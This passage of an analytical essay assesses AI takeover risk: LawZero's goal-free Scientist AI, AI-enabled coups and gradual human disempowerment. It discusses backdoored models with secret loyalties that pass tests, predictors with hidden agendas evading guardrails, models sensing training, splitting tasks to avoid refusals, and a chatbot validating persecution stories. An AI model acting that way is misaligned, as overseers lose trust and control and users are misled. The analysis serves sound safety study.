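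The economic argument is harder to answer. Carlsmith, writing separately from Gwern, estimated an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build the systems he worries about if they became feasible. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio accepted that people are demanding and building agents with goals. His short-term plan is to use the predictor to improve the guardrails around those agents.

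LawZero is also working on its own agents that would use the predictor. Their goals would have to be written in code that people can read and audit. This may be a sensible compromise, but it gives up the simplest reason to think Scientist AI is safe, which is that nothing in the system has a goal.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that only global coordination could end the race to build agents, and that countries would find it easier to agree if they could get most of AI's benefits more safely. That is plausible for medicine and science, where a good prediction is useful on its own, but much less so for trading, warfare and customer service, where people want the system to act.

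### Planning inside a predictor

Another objection is that a system may have to plan in order to predict well. To forecast a grandmaster's next chess move, a predictor has to find good moves, and to forecast a company's strategy, it has to work out what would benefit the company. A strong predictor would therefore contain much of what an agent needs, even if nobody intended to build an agent.

Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that a system can model an agent's planning without sharing the agent's aims. This is right, since a detective can work out how a burglar would enter a house without wanting to rob it. But the reply leaves open whether training might produce a predictor that also uses its planning ability for some aim of its own.

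The 2025 paper gives two reasons to doubt it. First, the world model halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Adding ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start, and a hidden agenda would probably need many more than ten, according to the paper. Second, a hidden agenda would use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions.

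This argument is weaker if the predictor already contains detailed models of planners because they help it predict people. The bits needed to describe those models are already counted, so a hidden agenda might need only a short extra instruction to act like one of the planners. In addition, the penalty applies to the theories, but the danger might be in the neural network that approximates the calculations. The paper acknowledges that such a network could contain beliefs it can't express in words, and that this problem is only partly solved.

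A system might also be dangerous with only partial agency. A predictor with a slight bias towards certain outcomes probably couldn't take over anything by itself. But if LawZero used it as a guardrail for a powerful agent, the agent would supply the skill, persistence and access to the world, and the predictor's bias might lead it to approve the action that was most important to block.

Restricting affordances has a similar weakness, because people may act on a system's answers. Its influence grows as they trust it more, so a predictor that has been right about everything for five years would have more influence than a new one with the same permitted outputs.

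### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero had published no results from a trained Scientist AI by late 2026. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the formal safety argument in July and proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published in November, says the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

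Important parts of the design are unfinished. The safety paper specifies what the system for attributing claims to sources must achieve but doesn't give a complete method for achieving it. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tested the proposed method of learning theories only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI models.

LawZero has published one experiment, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could often identify the sentence perfectly. Some could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training. The researchers suggest that a model might detect from such signals that it is in training. That would be a useful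 warning about current models, but the experiment is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

The lack of results matters because, according to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the agent it guards, or the agent may find a way round it. LawZero started with $40 million from donors, while the companies whose agents it hopes to guard keep improving their models. In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail. It may succeed, but such a guardrail would have learned by imitating people, so it would lack much of the protection that Scientist AI is supposed to offer.

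### One system, many developers

If developers could completely remove capability, generality or agency from a single system and keep it out, that system probably would not take over on its own initiative. A predictor with no goals would not attempt a takeover, a sufficiently narrow agent would lack the knowledge to carry one out, and a sufficiently weak agent would fail. The arguments for this are good, but nobody has tested them on a system strong enough to be dangerous.

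Keeping a property out is harder than removing it. Someone can give a system goals with a short program, or create a general system by connecting several narrow agents. Adding capability is usually harder because it takes research and computing power, but developers are already working on it. Removing goals preserves more useful abilities than removing generality or capability, but it is also the easiest change to reverse.

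A developer with full control over its system could make reversal much harder by keeping the model on its own servers, limiting how many linked questions a customer may ask, and requiring approval before any answer leads to an action. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor could forecast the effects, but other safeguards would also apply. These added safeguards make sense because the safety theorem covers the predictor but not the software around it.

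These measures reduce the risk only from the systems people apply them to. If 49 of 50 developers use a non-agentic predictor and the other builds a capable general agent, the predictors don't prevent a takeover by that agent. They might help people detect it or design defences, but a defence such as a vaccine can take months to test and manufacture, even if a predictor speeds up its design.

Preventing takeover when there are many developers therefore requires rules that apply to all of them and a way to detect violations. Bengio and colleagues say that technical solutions alone can't deal with misuse or with people turning the predictor into an agent, and call for legislation and international treaties. The rules would have to cover scaffolding and combinations of systems as well as individual models, since models that each pass inspection could be dangerous in combination. They would also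 need to limit what people may do with systems that have no goals of their own, because a small group could use an obedient system to seize power.

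## Loss of human control without a power-seeking AI

An AI system with no goals of its own has no reason to seek power, but the people who use it may have one. A small group could use obedient AI to seize a state. People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it from them if firms and governments gradually stop needing them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

### A coup with few supporters

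Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation. A general who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could do these jobs, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, even in an established democracy.

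Suppose a plot needs 500 people, each with a 1% chance of reporting it (both figures are invented). If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, the chance rises to 82%. The real difference may be smaller, because people don't make such decisions independently. An officer who expects everyone else to obey will probably obey too.

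Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him, and they would behave normally in every test until the army had installed them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

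Making AI more obedient could make this danger worse, because a perfectly obedient machine would fire on a crowd when a soldier might refuse. A commenter on the online post of *AI-enabled coups* notes a risk to the plotters, who would have to trust the AI in order to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have made its takeover much easier.

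### When people do the planning

Carlsmith's argument about takeover concerns AI that makes plans and understands what power would let it do. But people already do both, so a group that wants power may need AI only for its skill. An intelligence agency, for example, might have a model that is very good at breaking into networks and swaying public opinion but has no aims. The agency's officers would choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and work out how to respond if another country noticed. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, also had no aims, and the people behind it supplied years of planning and detailed intelligence.

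Together, the officers and the model have skill, plans and an understanding of power, so they seem to form an agent of the kind Carlsmith described, and this scenario still requires agency somewhere. But whether the agency lies in the people or in the AI affects what anyone can do about it. Police, courts and access controls already work on people, whereas keeping unwanted goals out of a powerful AI system is an unsolved technical problem. Human plotters also have to talk to each other and move money, which investigators may find easier to spot than a hidden goal inside a neural network. This danger also requires less of the AI, so it could arrive sooner than a takeover by a system that plans for itself.

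There is good reason to doubt that a handful of people could run a country this way, however, because they can direct only so many AI systems at once. Suppose ten plotters can each make 100 decisions a day, and 50,000 AI systems do the work of the police, the army and the civil service. If each system needs a human decision every day, the plotters can keep only 1,000 of them working. If each can go 50 days without one, the plotters can run all 50,000. As with the hackers, the work that people can't hand over sets the limit. So a coup by very few people probably needs AI with a lot of autonomy, though the AI needn't have ambitions of its own.

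### Whether the models would refuse

Research on people who use AI to gain power has been mostly theoretical. *PowerBench*, by Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), tested how 24 models from US and Chinese developers respond to such people. They wrote 576 requests for help, in settings ranging from personal relationships to government. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power without anyone else losing any, 14.5% of those in which someone else would lose power without the user gaining any, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from someone else.

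The models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. It's encouraging that they refused most often when the most people stood to lose. They still gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. However, some requests were set in fiction and none specified a violent or illegal method, so the right refusal rate for this set is well below 100%.

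The models' refusal rates also varied widely, from 1.0% of all the power-related requests to 35.1%. A plotter could choose a permissive model. He could also split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. A government or company that trains its own models can train them not to refuse. Refusals are therefore a better defence against outsiders than against the insiders who worry Davidson and colleagues.

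Martorell and colleagues also rewrote the requests so that they came from an AI agent. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for attempts to take power, and rose less for requests that the models tend to refuse for other reasons. These extra refusals might obstruct a plot in which one AI system gives orders to others, if the system giving orders identifies itself as AI.

### What would make a coup harder

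A rough way to apply the removal test is to count the people whose help the plotters need. Removing the AI's goals barely changes that number, because the plotters already have goals. If nobody restricted the questions they could ask, even a pure predictor such as Scientist AI could estimate which officers would resist.

Limiting autonomy does more. If a person had to approve every use of force, the plotters would again need thousands of people, any of whom could refuse. But this rule wouldn't restrain a head of government who could suspend it by signing an order, so the approval step would have to be built into the equipment, with the power to change it divided among several institutions.

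Generality matters because a state does many different things. A program that only flies drones could replace some soldiers, but the plotters would still need tax collectors, judges and people to run the railways. They could assemble a narrow system for each job, but every extra system needs people to build and maintain it, any of whom might reveal the plot. The AI also has to be capable enough to do the work, but it needn't do it better than the people it replaces, since a dictator may accept mediocre work from a system that never disobeys.

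Most of Davidson and colleagues' proposals concern who controls the AI. They want developers to check models for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the most capable models. They also want governments to buy critical systems from independent suppliers. If three suppliers each provided a third of an army's systems and one supplier's models had a secret loyalty, the other two-thirds could still resist.

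### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that needs no plotters. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need their work, even where nobody can vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence could weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought, without any AI system seeking power.

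A firm replaces its staff because AI is cheaper and rival firms are doing the same. The workers lose their wages and so some of their influence as customers. Managers may then let AI decide what to make and where to invest, because waiting for people to decide would make the firm slower than its competitors. Earlier machines were narrow, so people whose jobs disappeared could move to work that machines couldn't do. A sufficiently general AI could do the new jobs as well.

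A state that needs its citizens less has less reason to listen to them. Suppose that workers' wages and spending provide 80% of a government's revenue. If a tenth of the workers go on strike, the government loses 8% of its income, which it can hardly ignore. If AI companies come to pay most of the tax and workers provide only 5%, the same strike costs the government 0.5%. Some oil-funded states already depend little on taxing their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a warning. AI police and soldiers would remove another restraint, because a government could suppress protests without asking anyone to fire on their neighbours. Citizens would also find it harder to challenge laws that AI had drafted and interpreted if nobody could follow the reasoning.

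In the past, a community whose beliefs stopped it from feeding itself or raising children didn't last long, so the beliefs that survived were at least compatible with human life. If AI does the productive work and creates most of the culture, including stories, songs and news, beliefs could spread even if they were bad for the people who held them.

Changes in one of these areas can speed up changes in the others. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies will be reluctant to restrict them, so the companies can replace more workers. If the government then spends less on schools, people will be worse at the jobs that remain, which gives employers another reason to use AI. People who spend their evenings with AI companions may come to feel that AI should own property, and vote accordingly. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey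 of 272 experts, imagines the three largest private AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

Sienicki and Sienicki observe that each decision to delegate to AI could be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions. For the same reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems and no single defining event.

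### Which property the slow version needs

The relevant measure for this risk is the share of society's essential work, including its decisions and defence, for which institutions still need people. Removing the AI's goals hardly changes this share. A program that processes insurance claims replaces the clerk whether or not it has goals, because the insurer wants the claims processed and the resulting profit. The insurer supplies the goal, much as the plotters do in a coup, although nobody at the company wants anyone to lose power.

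Limiting an AI's autonomy preserves some jobs, but perhaps not many. If insurance clerks can approve an AI's decision on a claim in a twentieth of the time they used to spend processing one, five clerks can do the work of 100. Those five could still stop a bad decision, but after a year of correct ones they might approve the rest without reading them. They also couldn't strike as effectively as 100 clerks, because the insurer could replace five people within days.

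Generality probably matters most, because it determines how many roles AI can fill and whether displaced workers can find other work. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that generality, combined with autonomy and intelligence, would let AI replace people wholesale. A large enough collection of narrow systems could have the same effect, but firms would have to develop them one occupation at a time, so workers and governments would have longer to adapt.

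The AI also has to be good and cheap enough that employers prefer it to human workers, which is a much lower requirement than being able to overpower humanity. It must be widely deployed too, because one firm replacing its entire staff has no effect on a country's politics, while the whole economy doing so might.

### Everyone, or everyone except the owners

Even if people stop earning wages, somebody will own the companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore argues that, unless AI is misaligned, the likely result is a concentration of power among a few people. It adds that Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument doesn't show why the owners would lose out too. The owners would receive the income that used to go to workers, and AI could manage their investments. Governments could tax AI's output and give the money to everyone else.

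Some invented figures show how much depends on that tax. An economy produces $100 billion a year, of which $60 billion is wages and $40 billion is profit. The least wealthy 90% of people get four-fifths of the wages and a tenth of the profit, or $52 billion in total. AI then makes the economy five times as large, and all of its income becomes profit. If the 90% still get a tenth of the profit, they receive $50 billion, slightly less than before. A 20% tax on profits, shared equally among everyone, would raise their income to $130 billion. But they would need a government willing to collect the tax, and they could no longer hurt that government by withholding their work.

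Kulveit and colleagues could reply that owners may keep their shares and still lose control. Most shareholders already know little about what their companies do. A chief executive who notices that the firm's AI is doing harm may be unable to stop it without losing to a rival whose AI does the same. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself sketches a version in which hundreds of firms sell slightly misaligned AI, and the people who supervise it least get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. But in a world with a few leading countries and AI companies, perhaps only dozens of people would have to agree to slow down. If their AI was truthful, it could warn them what was coming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

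History gives some support to this view. Kings did lose power to parliaments, but Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France fought to keep theirs and were executed. Powerful people seldom give up power without resisting, so if AI did displace the last few human rulers, the final stage might look more like an ordinary takeover. The concentration of power seems the better-supported half of the argument, and that alone would be bad for anyone who isn't one of the owners.

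### Resistance and its limits

People may notice what is happening and object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. These scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have usually provoked conflict, campaigns and attempts at control. People also react to what they expect, so fear of unemployment could produce a political movement long before most people lose their jobs. Such opposition makes a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička doesn't think it makes the future safe, since the conflict could itself be very disruptive.

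Existing political rights would help people resist a gradual loss of control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, notes that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Because the loss would be slow, they could notice it and respond, whereas a coup might be over before anyone understood it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way to regain it.

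How well people can defend their influence depends partly on how well institutions already serve them. According to *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues' framework assumes that institutions serve people well enough today for corrections to work. If they don't, people have less influence to lose, but also less ability to protect what they have. The post also describes Subramanyam Sahoo's account, in which people hand work to AI because it is more efficient, lose the skills they no longer use, and then find it increasingly hard to resist.

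Capable AI could also strengthen citizens. Aguirre thinks AI tools could improve democratic processes and help people govern AI itself, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Such an assistant could read a 900-page bill overnight and tell a nurse which clause would cut her pension, work that now takes a lobbyist. People would be better informed and better organised, but this would not make employers or armies need people again, so it would protect them mainly where votes still affect decisions.

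### Early evidence from conversations

Nobody has measured gradual disempowerment directly, but researchers have looked for smaller changes that could contribute to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values. In the worst of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, or wrote a user's romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges. Some users later regretted sending the messages.

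Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a conversation alone usually doesn't show what the user did next.

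Sharma and colleagues say that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is more permanent and structural than anything in these conversations. Somebody who lets a chatbot write a love letter still has a vote and a job. They propose that the two are linked because people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could start to drift away from those values while people are still nominally doing it.

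In the same study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects people with money to choose culture that is good for them, partly because those who choose badly will visibly do worse and others will avoid copying them. That may happen over years, but by then a company that trains its chatbot on current user ratings will have moved it toward the potentially harmful conversations.

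*PowerBench* hints at how AI could shift power without anyone intending it. For requests in which one side would take power from the other, the odds of refusal were 16% lower when the US was losing power than when it was gaining it. This gap did not clearly differ between American and Chinese models. It is small, and the test doesn't show that any power has moved as a result, but a small bias shared by many models could affect a very large number of requests.

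People who want to guard against these changes have the most influence before they happen. A tax on AI profits would be easiest to pass while employers still need most voters' work, but that is also when the fewest voters would see a reason for it.
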